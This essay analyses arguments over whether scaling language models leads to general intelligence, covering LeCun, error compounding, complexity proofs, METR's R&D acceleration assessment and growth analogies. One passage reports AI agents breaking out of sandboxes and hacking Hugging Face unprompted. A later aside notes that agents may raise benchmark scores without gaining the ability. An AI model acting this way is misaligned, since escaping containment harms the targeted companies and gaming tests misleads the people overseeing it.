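LeCun supports his case with what machines still can't do. Nam quotes him saying that any teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, yet fully self-driving cars do not exist, and that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him calling language models "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video or industrial sensor data. That overstates the problem, since leading models already take images as input, but robots do lag far behind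 chatbots.

LeCun applies the argument to software too, where it is much weaker. He told Nam's audience that a system needs to predict consequences in "the real world or the digital world". In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an October interview for Fortune, Forlini (2026) asked him about a string of incidents with rogue agents, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He may well be right about the sandboxes, but breaking into a company's computers takes a series of actions, most of which are useful only for what they make possible later. An agent might manage this partly by trying things until something works, but it is hard to believe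 that it could do so without any ability to anticipate results.

LeCun accepts that language models are useful. Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, quotes him saying that there is a market for them, but that they will not lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun has a financial stake in this view through AMI Labs, which Gamble lists as a portfolio company of the investment firm Zetta and which has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University. His opponents have even more money invested in the opposite view, so it seems best to judge both sides by their arguments.

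If LeCun is right, the strict reading fails. He thinks the broad one fails too, because no series of small improvements to a language model will turn it into a world model. Whether that follows depends on what counts as small. JEPA is also a large neural network that learns by prediction from a lot of data, so if it succeeded, some people would call it scaling with a better training target. LeCun's argument also does not rule out the indirect reading, because he concedes that language models are good at code and mathematics, and AI research consists largely of both.

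### How fast do errors add up?

LeCun has another argument, which he has used in talks since 2023, and which concerns text as much as the physical world. Language models are autoregressive, which means that each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next. If one token takes the answer off course, everything after it builds on the mistake. Let *e* be the chance that any one step goes irrecoverably wrong, and suppose that the steps are independent. The chance of getting through *n* steps without a mistake is then

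(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a run of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that models of this kind cannot produce long, correct answers, and that fixing the problem requires a redesign.

The formula is correct, but it assumes that *e* stays the same and that the system never recovers from an error. If *e* falls to 0.1% a step, the 1,000-step run succeeds 37% of the time, as the 100-step run did before. In general, cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a system manage runs about ten times as long. So even on LeCun's assumptions, run length has no fixed ceiling as long as scaling keeps reducing errors.

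Recovery matters just as much. Suppose the system notices and repairs a share *c* of its errors. Only the rest do lasting damage, so the chance of success becomes

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

| Error rate per step | Share of errors repaired | Chance that a 1,000-step run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0.004% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 95% | 61% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.1% | None | 37% |

Repairs take steps too, and those steps can go wrong. If each repair takes 20 steps, the 1,000-step job grows to about 1,250 steps on average, and the 90% in the table drops only to 88%. But if each repair took more than 100 steps, it would cause more than one new error on average, and the system might never finish.

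How soon the system detects an error also matters. Suppose a test can check a 1,000-step job perfectly after every ten steps, and the system redoes any block of ten that fails. Each block succeeds about 90% of the time, so the whole job takes about 1,106 steps. If the only check comes at the end, the system needs about 23,000 complete attempts. This helps explain why AI agents do so much better at programming, where tests are fast and easy to run, than at, say, running a business, where it may take a year to learn that a decision was bad.

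Current models do go back and correct their mistakes, especially after reinforcement learning has rewarded them for reaching right answers by any route. The argument therefore no longer shows that the design must fail, but it does identify which errors to measure. These are the errors a system can't notice, perhaps because the misunderstanding that caused them also hides them, and the errors it can't undo, such as sending a mistaken email. If one error in twenty is of this kind, the system can't get past the 61% in the table, even if it corrects all the others. No formula can settle whether a larger model would be better at noticing its own misunderstandings.

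### A proof of impossibility

The arguments so far allow that some other machine could learn what language models can't. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved the much stronger result that creating humanlike or human-level cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow so fast with its size that no realistic computer can handle large cases.

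"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes a hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who must find a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves in a humanlike way. She can draw as many error-free data items as she has time for, each pairing a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

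The bar for success is very low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviors, and people would consider 10 of them in a given situation. A program that picks at random chooses one of those 10 in 1% of cases. Ingenia only has to find a program that beats this by a small margin, and she only has to succeed some of the time. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but for situations of length *n* it must stay above 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that a suitable program exists. They deny only that anyone can find it in a reasonable time, not that the mind is a kind of computation.

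The proof connects Ingenia's task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that computer scientists already knew to be hard. You get samples from some source, each consisting of a string of bits and one further bit. You are guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts the further bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and you have to say which. A good cipher shows why this is hard. Anyone with the key can predict every bit, but the output looks random to everyone else. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable.

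Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method that always works. You could feed it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were human behavior, then test the resulting program on fresh samples. If it beat a coin toss, you would know that a perfect program exists, and if it didn't, you would know that none does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia's method can't exist.

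Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems humanlike in casual tests but not in strict ones. If they are right, this counts against all three readings, because their theorem covers every learning method, including those not yet discovered.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the weak point in the proof. The data come from people in the informal argument, but in the proof they can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including ciphers. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from *every* such source, which computer scientists had known in some form since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behavior is hard to learn from.

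Guerzhoy illustrates this by applying the proof to other tasks. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, on which neural networks learned to recognize objects in 2012. If you replace "human behavior" with "ImageNet labels", every step of the proof works just as it did before, so it would show that what those networks did was intractable. It would also show that telling dark images from bright ones is intractable, but that task is easy, so something must be wrong with the argument.

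Networks can learn to recognize photographs because photographs have structure. Neighboring points tend to have similar colors, and a cat in the left half of the picture looks like a cat in the right half. Convolutional networks, which LeCun pioneered, are designed to suit this structure. Human behavior has structure too. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. A learning method needs to suit the structure of the world it is in, so it doesn't matter how well it does on ciphers.

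A defender of the theorem could look for a cipher in human behavior, since people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, and some algorithms scramble their input thoroughly. Guerzhoy answers that people usually write down the intermediate steps, which makes learning much easier if the data include them. Failing to guess the output of somebody's secret code also wouldn't make a network less intelligent, since people can't guess it either. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and nobody has shown mathematically that human behavior is easy to learn from. A better proof of impossibility might someday exist, but it would need a precise description of how people behave.

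Even a repaired theorem would be about imitating people. General intelligence, in the sense of being able to do what people can do, doesn't require a machine to do it the way they would. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person, but it would probably do poorly on a strict test of whether it makes the moves people make.

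## The case for scaling plus new ideas

Some researchers think scaling will provide most of what general intelligence requires, but that a few important ideas are still missing. Those ideas could come from people or, on the indirect reading, from scaled-up AI systems.

### People supply the missing ideas

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and, as its chief scientist, helped lead its bet on scale. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that an age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. In his account, researchers tried many ideas from 2012 to 2020, then spent five years mostly scaling up a single recipe. Companies liked the recipe because it was a safer investment than research, which might produce nothing. But the supply of text is limited, and Sutskever doubted that making everything a hundred times larger would transform what models can do.

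His main reason was that models generalize much worse than people. He imagined one student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who practices for 100 hours and also does well. You would expect the second to have the better career, but models are like the first. He also thought models needed a better sense of how a task is going before it ends. A mathematician often notices after an hour that an approach is failing, but a model rewarded only for its final answer gets no signal until it has finished.

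A few days later Sutskever added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. The rising test scores of 2026 therefore don't contradict him. A scaled-up model that learned an unfamiliar job with as little practice as a person needs would be evidence against his view. He hasn't said publicly what the missing idea is. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has far less compute than OpenAI, so it would benefit commercially if ideas mattered more than scale.

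Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that developers should push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and could be all of it. He guessed that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed, and repeated that guess at Davos in January 2026. The gaps he listed there were learning from few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Although he listed more than two gaps, one idea could close several of them. For example, a system that learned efficiently from each day's experience would have much of the first three.

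A single change of method can matter. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models.

Researchers don't agree on what the next such change should be. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose replacing one large model with a system of specialized agents. They argue that a single model has to learn a function of all *D* features of the world, so with *N* examples its error falls only as N^(−1/*D*). If an agent handles one kind of task, involving *d* features, its error falls as N^(−1/*d*). Halving the error takes about a million times as much data if *D* is 20, but 16 times as much if *d* is 4.

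The calculation assumes that the single model finds no structure in its data, while the agents are given the right division of tasks. Real networks do find structure, for example in photographs. Developers already run teams of agents, so many people would count this proposal as part of current systems.

### Scaled systems find the missing ideas

The indirect reading is that models take over parts of AI research and speed it up, so researchers find the missing methods sooner.

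In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) points out that current systems solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but can't independently run a successful medium-sized internet business. If AI research is more like mathematics than like running a business, systems with such uneven abilities could do a lot of it without being generally intelligent.

How much sooner the ideas arrive depends on whether the gains build on each other. If research permanently doubles in speed, ideas that were ten years away arrive in five. If it runs at twice the old speed in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, they arrive in two and a half. Genewein and colleagues discuss this kind of accelerating growth, but note that in finite systems friction usually slows it long before it becomes runaway growth. Nobody knows at what point friction would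 slow the acceleration of AI research.

### Is research going faster?

The best evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens.

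METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for this lower figure is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

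METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the effects add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was before.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid accelerating other AI developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up, and details of bottlenecks. Readers would most need this information to judge whether the acceleration can continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from the assessment that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but regrets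 that the supporting analysis is missing.

Anthropic's own numbers are similar. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

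If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates by how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each multiplies effective compute by 3 a year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the pace means raising that factor to 9², or 81. If compute still contributes only a factor of 3, algorithms must contribute 27, or 3³, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast.

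Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labor × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, tripling the rate takes nine times the labor. Cotra allows for uncertainty at each stage and gets a range of four to nine. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the estimate to about ten, as if every researcher at Anthropic did ten days of work each day.

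Anthropic's staff estimate that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold, which seems to support the tenfold figure, but people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an experiment in early 2025, programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tenfold figure also depends heavily on the square root. If labor mattered less than experiments, the same doubling would imply that researchers had sped up much more, which would be hard to believe.

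### Which parts of research can agents do?

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organization. The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that when researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them in October, up from 23% in March.

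*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of the time on complex code for serving models to users.

These rates are hard to compare over time because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. They probably assign harder tasks as the agents improve, so the rise from 23% to 46% probably understates the progress. In the September study, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, the study's success rates are too high.

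The figures also make Cotra's estimate look high. If agents did 46% of a researcher's work instantly and were no help with the rest, the researcher would finish in 54% of the time, a 1.85-fold speed-up. For a tenfold speed-up, agents would have to take over nine-tenths of the work or greatly speed up the parts they can't do alone. Both sets of numbers could be right, because OpenAI and Anthropic may differ and agents can run useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. I still put more weight on the task data than on a figure derived from a simple model.

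### Where the chain could break

Agents might speed up everything except research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. OpenAI's September figures show agents doing very little high-level planning, and people there still set the priorities and judge the results. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

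Agents that are poor at picking research ideas can partly make up for it by testing more of them. If one in ten of an expert's ideas works and one in a hundred of an agent's does, the agent needs ten times as many experiments for each success. That is practical when each experiment takes little compute. But some ideas only prove useful in large models, where a single test can take a great deal of compute, which limits how many ideas the agent can try.

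An incident at OpenAI suggests that compute is already scarce. In August the company restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and within a week the computing power allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2%. Researchers quickly moved other experiments onto the freed processors, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of experiments waiting. Working faster would lengthen that queue, and would help only if researchers also chose better experiments or found ways to run them with less compute.

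Some results are also hard to score. AI systems can find ideas that people have missed, and Genewein and colleagues mention a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. But a computer can check a proof in minutes. It is harder to evaluate an agent's proposal for how models could keep learning after release. A quick test can show whether a model remembers last week's facts, but it may take a year to find out whether a year of experience has made the model better at its job or slowly corrupted it.

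Supporters of the indirect reading can reply that many of the missing abilities already have tests. The ARC puzzles measure learning from a few examples, and Hendrycks and colleagues score long-term memory storage. An agent can work to raise these scores as it does on other benchmarks, although it may find ways to raise them without producing the ability.

The last step has much less evidence than the first two. METR measured faster progress on an index of benchmarks, but such progress can come from many small improvements to the existing recipe, so the result supports the broad reading at least as well as the indirect one. Evidence for the indirect reading specifically would require agents to come up with a method that both sides recognize as new.

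### Does this concede the critics' point?

If general intelligence needs a breakthrough in continual learning, then larger versions of current systems are not enough, and Sutton is right about what they lack. This is true whether a person or an AI agent makes the breakthrough. LeCun could accept Sutskever's claim that something important will still be missing, but they would disagree about whether language models are a foundation to build on, as Hassabis thinks, or a dead end.

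The other answer is that the critics' point may not matter much in practice. Many people ask whether scaling is enough because they want to know if AGI is coming soon. If scaled systems can find the missing idea within a couple of years, a government that ignored AGI because language models lack something essential would be badly unprepared, even though it was right about the models.

Both answers can be correct, because one is about how general intelligence works and the other is about when it arrives. The second, however, depends on the step with the least evidence. It is also hard to refute, since someone can always say that AGI is one more idea away. Hassabis's list makes it easier to test by identifying the gaps in advance. If developers close all of them and the resulting system still falls well short of people, his estimate of one or two breakthroughs was too low.

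## Growth analogies and the counter-analogies

Both sides also argue by analogy. In a growth analogy, current AI will mature into general intelligence as a child matures into an adult. In a counter-analogy, current AI can never become general intelligence however much it improves, just as a horse can never become a locomotive. These comparisons probably reach far more people than scaling laws do, and it is easy to miss the argument they contain.

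### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing proposed the oldest of the growth analogies in 1950. He suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. Proudfoot (2017) explains that Turing's "guiding principle" was to follow the way intelligence develops in people. Turing traced the adult mind to its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because then programmers could imitate it easily.

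Turing's analogy between a learning machine and a child suggests that teaching can replace most of the programming, and pretraining has largely confirmed this. But Turing didn't think every machine that could learn would reach adult intelligence. He expected the first child machines to be poor, and proposed teaching one, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. LeCun could accept all of this and still argue that the language model is one of the child machines to discard.

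Turing also compared machines to atomic piles (early nuclear reactors). A neutron entering a pile that is too small causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He asked whether a machine could likewise become "supercritical", so that one idea put into it would lead to a whole theory. Supporters of scaling could rely more on this comparison, because the two piles contain the same materials and differ only in size. Turing classed it among "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments, and the same description fits most of the comparisons in this debate.

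The child machine idea has recently reappeared in work on a model's character. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) discusses "model raising", a proposal to teach a model values from the start of training instead of adding them after it has acquired its skills. The proposal is not a forecast about general intelligence.

### Tiger cubs, and what "grown" means

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, said in a 2025 television interview that people developing AI are like someone with a very cute tiger cub. He said that person should worry unless they can be sure the cub won't want to kill them when it grows up. Hinton was warning about danger, but his comparison assumes that the cub will grow up. A listener persuaded by the warning may accept the growth too, without having heard any argument for it.

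Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI is "grown, not crafted". They mean that engineers design the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, but nobody designs the parameters themselves or understands most of what they do. The phrase describes how developers make these systems and doesn't imply that the systems mature, though people often take it for a growth analogy. A salt crystal also grows without anyone placing its atoms, but it only becomes a bigger salt crystal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to become far more capable than people, but they need other arguments to support that prediction.

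### Aschenbrenner's ladder

The growth analogy with the most numbers behind it comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His 2024 essay, Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, turns a trend in compute into a forecast of AGI by 2027. The argument has four steps:

1. **Measure the past.** GPT-4, from 2023, took roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, from 2019. Better algorithms added another factor of 10 to 100. Effective compute therefore grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.
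2. **Extend the trend.** Compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and companies were planning much larger data centers. Aschenbrenner expected 3 to 6 more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5.
3. **Grade the models.** GPT-2 was roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler.
4. **Add another jump of the same size.** If that much growth took models from preschool to the end of high school, as much again should take them to the level of PhDs and other experts, which Aschenbrenner counts as AGI.

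Researchers can estimate and check the quantities in the first two steps. The last two rely on the comparison to school grades. To get from "another factor of 100,000" to "as smart as a PhD", Aschenbrenner has to assume that equal growth in effective compute moves a model equally far through the school levels. The compute data can't support this assumption because they don't measure a model's school level.

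In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) recalls that in 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He told them to use a name like "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood something. We can do the same with school grades by calling GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 levels A, B and C. Everybody knows what comes after high school, but the letters don't suggest what comes after C. The trend then predicts that a level D will arrive by 2027 and will be better than C, but not what D will be able to do.

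OpenAI's leaders have graded the same models differently. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, gave her grades in June 2024, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave his at GPT-5's launch in August 2025.

| Model | Aschenbrenner | Murati | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Elementary schooler | Toddler | High-school student |
| GPT-4 | Smart high-schooler | Smart high-schooler | College student |
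| Next stage | PhD or expert | PhD, for specific tasks | PhD-level expert |

The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 corresponds to about fifteen years of growing up in Murati's analogy and about four in Altman's. Yet all three analogies put a PhD next, perhaps because it is the highest academic degree.

Aschenbrenner also remarks that AI is developing about three times as fast as a child. That is about right if GPT-2 and GPT-4, released four years apart, were comparable to a four-year-old and a seventeen-year-old. Another four years at that pace gives a thirty-year-old, who could be a new expert. Four more give a forty-three-year-old, but middle age is not usually considered a higher level of intelligence. The comparison therefore works as a forecast only for the ages at which people become more capable each year.

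The grades rest largely on what people found impressive at the time and, for GPT-4, on exams such as the SAT, where it beat the vast majority of high-school students. Lawfare calls the claim that GPT-4 was as smart as a bright high-schooler Aschenbrenner's first leap of faith. We can infer a lot from a student's exam score because we already know what else students can do. Anyone who passes calculus can also remember last week's lesson, but GPT-4 could pass without that ability. A single age can also fit a model poorly, as results from Google's older LaMDA show. Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Machines and Children*, tested it with tasks adapted from classic child psychology experiments. LaMDA averaged 4.33 out of 5 on social and moral understanding, where 5 meant doing as well as a child, but only 1.34 on working out causes.

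Aschenbrenner calls his comparison of AI models to students at different grade levels "highly imperfect" and warns that progress could stall, for example if developers run out of data. He uses the grade levels to predict how capable models will become, but part of his argument holds without them. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best models went from about 5% in 2021 to 50% in 2022 and over 90% by 2024, so it was reasonable to expect them to do better on harder tests too.

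The ladder is not an argument for the strict reading, because Aschenbrenner also relies on "unhobbling", which means removing handicaps such as the lack of long-term memory or the inability to use a computer. He expects models that can do AI research to solve any remaining problems, which is the indirect reading.

### Climbing trees to reach the moon

In the best-known counter-analogy, researchers who thought their programs were bringing them closer to real AI are like someone claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized AI research from the 1960s on, credited the analogy to his brother Stuart, an engineer.

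Dreyfus used the analogy to illustrate the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that AI research moves along a continuum that ends in general intelligence, so that any improvement, "no matter how trivial", counts as progress. In 2012 Dreyfus added that calling something a first step already assumes that there will be a successful last step. Early success might only mean that researchers have not yet reached the serious obstacle, which in his view had always been common sense.

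Mitchell lists this fallacy first among four that lead people to make overconfident predictions about AI. Commentators hailed Deep Blue as a first step in an AI revolution, IBM called its quiz-playing system Watson a first step into a new era of computing, and GPT-3 was later called "a step toward general intelligence". Deep Blue is the clearest case because it could only play chess.

The fallacy is a gap in an argument, so pointing it out doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Mitchell's article mentions a 1958 *New York Times* report that the US Navy had revealed the "embryo of an electronic computer" that it expected to walk, talk, see and write. The machine was the perceptron, a simple neural network. By 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown that it could solve only very limited problems, and the newspaper's growth analogy looked ridiculous. But today's networks descend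 from the perceptron and can talk, see and write, so it now looks more like a first step than it did in 1969.

The charge also has less force against a trend than against a single success. Someone who cites GPT-3 alone as a step toward general intelligence is assuming that such systems are on a path toward it. Improvement by the same kind of system at hundreds of unrelated tasks is evidence of such a path, though not evidence that the path reaches general intelligence.

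The roboticist Brooks uses aircraft in his analogy instead of monkeys. However good aircraft become, they will never fly to the moon, because that takes rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks admits he held the belief before he found the analogy. He also points out that nobody knows how deep our "gravity well" is, meaning how far current methods are from human-level intelligence. On a planet twice as wide as Earth and equally dense, gravity would be twice as strong, and today's rockets might not reach orbit either.

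The monkey and the aircraft do get closer to the moon, so the comparisons allow for years of real progress. They predict that progress will stop at some point, but not where. Building aircraft also turned out to be a useful step toward the moon. The aircraft manufacturers Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas built the three stages of the rocket that took people there. Hassabis could use Brooks's analogy to illustrate his own view that scaling needs one or two breakthroughs.

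### Skyscrapers and horses

Other counter-analogies are meant to show that there has been no progress toward general intelligence. In 2012 the physicist David Deutsch wrote that trying to build an AGI before anyone understands how one would work is like building ever taller skyscrapers in the hope that one of them will fly.

Deutsch was arguing against trying to build AGI without understanding it, though people quote this against scaling. In an abridged version of the essay on the Oxford Martin School website (2012), he argues that AGI must be possible because a computer can in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain. But he says that people can create new explanations by guessing and criticizing their guesses, and that no existing program does anything of that kind. He therefore doesn't count better chess programs and chatbots as partial successes. Siskin's *Knowledge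 Creation and AI* summarizes a later talk by Deutsch with the line "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI", and Deutsch has since told The Spectator that existing language models are not the way to get to AGI.

The obvious counterexample is evolution, which produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Deutsch could answer that evolution took billions of years, but that would make understanding a shortcut rather than a requirement. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that developers can grow a superhuman AI without knowing how it works, which is a large part of what frightens them. Like those who cite primate brains in favor of scaling, Deutsch starts from the relatively small difference in DNA between humans and chimpanzees. He concludes that a single idea may be missing, while they conclude that a larger brain was nearly enough.

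In *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results* (2020), the writer Cory Doctorow said he could see no path from improvements in machine learning to general AI, any more than from horse-breeding to the internal combustion engine. He returned to the analogy in his 2026 book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, writing that "no horse is going to foal a locomotive" (quoted in brettworks, *Resonant Thoughts*, 2026).

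Doctorow's horses and Aschenbrenner's ladder have the same form:

| | Aschenbrenner's ladder | Doctorow's horses |
|---|---|---|
| Source case | A preschooler grows into a high-school student and later an expert | Breeders keep improving horses, but no mare gives birth to a locomotive |
| Claimed likeness | Models improve with scale as children do with age | Developers improve models as breeders improve horses |
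| Conclusion | More scaling will produce an expert, and so AGI | More scaling will never produce general intelligence |

Both analogies start from the premise that the models have improved. They differ only in what they compare the models to, and in each case we already know the outcome. Children grow up, and locomotives are built in factories, not bred from horses. Nobody has seen what a language model turns into, so choosing either comparison assumes the answer. A new benchmark record can't decide between them, because it would fit either a child moving up a grade or a horse winning another race. A reader who commented on Doctorow's 2020 article objected that "we're breeding machine intelligence", not horses, which also assumes what it needs to show.

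The choice of analogy also depends partly on how general intelligence is defined. A locomotive is a different kind of thing from a horse, so the comparison suits anyone who, like Deutsch, thinks of general intelligence as a different kind of program. It suits OpenAI's charter much less well, because the charter defines AGI by its performance, as outperforming people at most paid work. Under that definition, a system of the same kind as today's would qualify if it performed well enough.

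The locomotive analogy in Doctorow's book is also about consciousness, since the sentence before it refers to "a conscious being". The review *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety* (2026) objects that a system can be capable and dangerous without being conscious, and that Doctorow doesn't engage with the evidence on scaling. The first objection is right, and none of the definitions of AGI discussed earlier requires consciousness. The second is less fair to the 2020 article, which at least argues that machine learning finds correlations without understanding causes, so it can't tell when it is making a mistake.

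The same article contains a better analogy than the one about horses. People understood pistons long before anyone built an internal combustion engine, but blacksmiths could not hammer metal precisely enough. The best of them might have made a working piston by making many and discarding the bad ones, but the engine would still have been unreliable. To improve it, they would have had to replace hammering with casting and machining.

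The old method in this comparison lacks precision, so the equivalent sign in AI would be systems whose best work keeps improving while their reliability does not. A smith with an accurate gauge could work around the imprecision by keeping only the pistons that fit, and developers do much the same when they run an agent's code against tests and discard whatever fails. Doctorow's argument is therefore strongest for work that is hard to check.

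## What the growth analogies assume about current systems

A toddler who can't tie a shoelace will almost certainly learn to within a few years. We can say this because we know a good deal about toddlers. Someone who compares a language model to a child or a tiger cub assumes that five of the same things are true of the model:

1. There is a single mature form for it to grow into.
2. It is already a young member of that kind.
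3. The process that improves it leads toward the mature form.
4. The abilities it lacks are late, not absent.
5. Intelligence comes in amounts, so a system with more of it is closer to maturity.

### Is there a single mature form?

Alison Gopnik doubts this even for people, because growing up involves losses as well as gains. She told Scientific American that young children learn quickly and flexibly, but that their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners. In an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, she compares childhood to the start of simulated annealing, a search method in which a computer first tries very different solutions, then gradually shifts to small improvements. She describes a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He banged the avocado and turned it over,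 which was a poor way to eat it but a good way to learn about both objects.

If flexibility and planning conflict, children lose some flexibility as they become adults who plan better. Definitions of AGI differ in a similar way. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard, while Chollet looks for efficient learning, at which a four-year-old may do better than a professor. A system could therefore get closer to one standard while moving away from the other.

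Gopnik thinks similar limits apply to machines, but they may be easier to get around. A person has one brain, which can't be a child's and an adult's at the same time. Developers can run many copies of a model, with some proposing unlikely ideas and others checking them. Language models also have a temperature setting that controls how often they pick less probable tokens, though this is much cruder than a child's experimenting. If general intelligence turns out to belong to a team of specialized copies, the comparison with a child is misleading, because a child grows into a single adult.

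### Young minds or new libraries?

In the *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues deny that large models are intelligent agents, even immature ones. They describe an intelligent agent as one that perceives and acts on a changing world, builds models of it, revises them as evidence comes in and sets itself new goals. They think large models belong with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use what other people know.

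For example, a baker who sees that the market price of wheat has risen can buy less of it without knowing about the drought that caused the increase. The price leaves out nearly all the detail but keeps what the baker needs. A language model likewise compresses a huge amount of human writing into something people can use. Someone who asks it for a job application letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants.

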